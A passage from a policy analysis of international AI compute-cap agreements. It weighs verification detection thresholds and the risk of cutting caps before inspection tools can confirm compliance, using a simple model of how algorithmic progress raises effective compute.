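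This reply can demand too much confidence. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, far below the 80% or 95% that a cautious government might request. A milestone set at 95% could therefore delay a cut that both states would have obeyed. At 32%, however, 68% of attempted secret advances would still succeed, which may be too many for a government that doubts its rival is calculating rationally.

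A rough comparison shows when an unverified cut is worth the risk. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and the collapse of the agreement would let developers return at once to runs of 10^27. Over two years with g = 3, a freeze would raise effective compute 9-fold, and an immediate collapse would raise it 900-fold. If each tenfold increase does one unit of harm, the freeze does 0.95 units and the collapse 2.95. The unverified cut is then better only if it adds less than a 32% chance of collapse (0.95/2.95). The threshold is 44% at g = 6 and 55% at g = 16.

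These thresholds would be lower if a collapse did further harm, for example by ending inspections and starting a race. They would be higher if the freeze might also collapse, or if an unverified cut would hold for a year or more before failing.

Waiting is therefore most reasonable when governments mainly fear each other, algorithmic progress is slow, and inspectors are improving faster than the task is getting harder. The parties then lose little by waiting and can expect a verified cut later. They can't expect one if deadlock or obstruction is causing the delay, or if v is below g. A government that mainly fears the technology also has less reason to wait, because even a cut that only one side honours may reduce the danger.

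The hardest case is when algorithms improve quickly, verification tools improve slowly, and governments distrust each other. Each year of waiting makes the cut harder to check, but cutting before the tools are ready invites cheating. A deadline or a vote could force the cut through without making it verifiable. To make the cut both safe and timely, the parties would have to slow algorithmic progress or give inspectors much more access.
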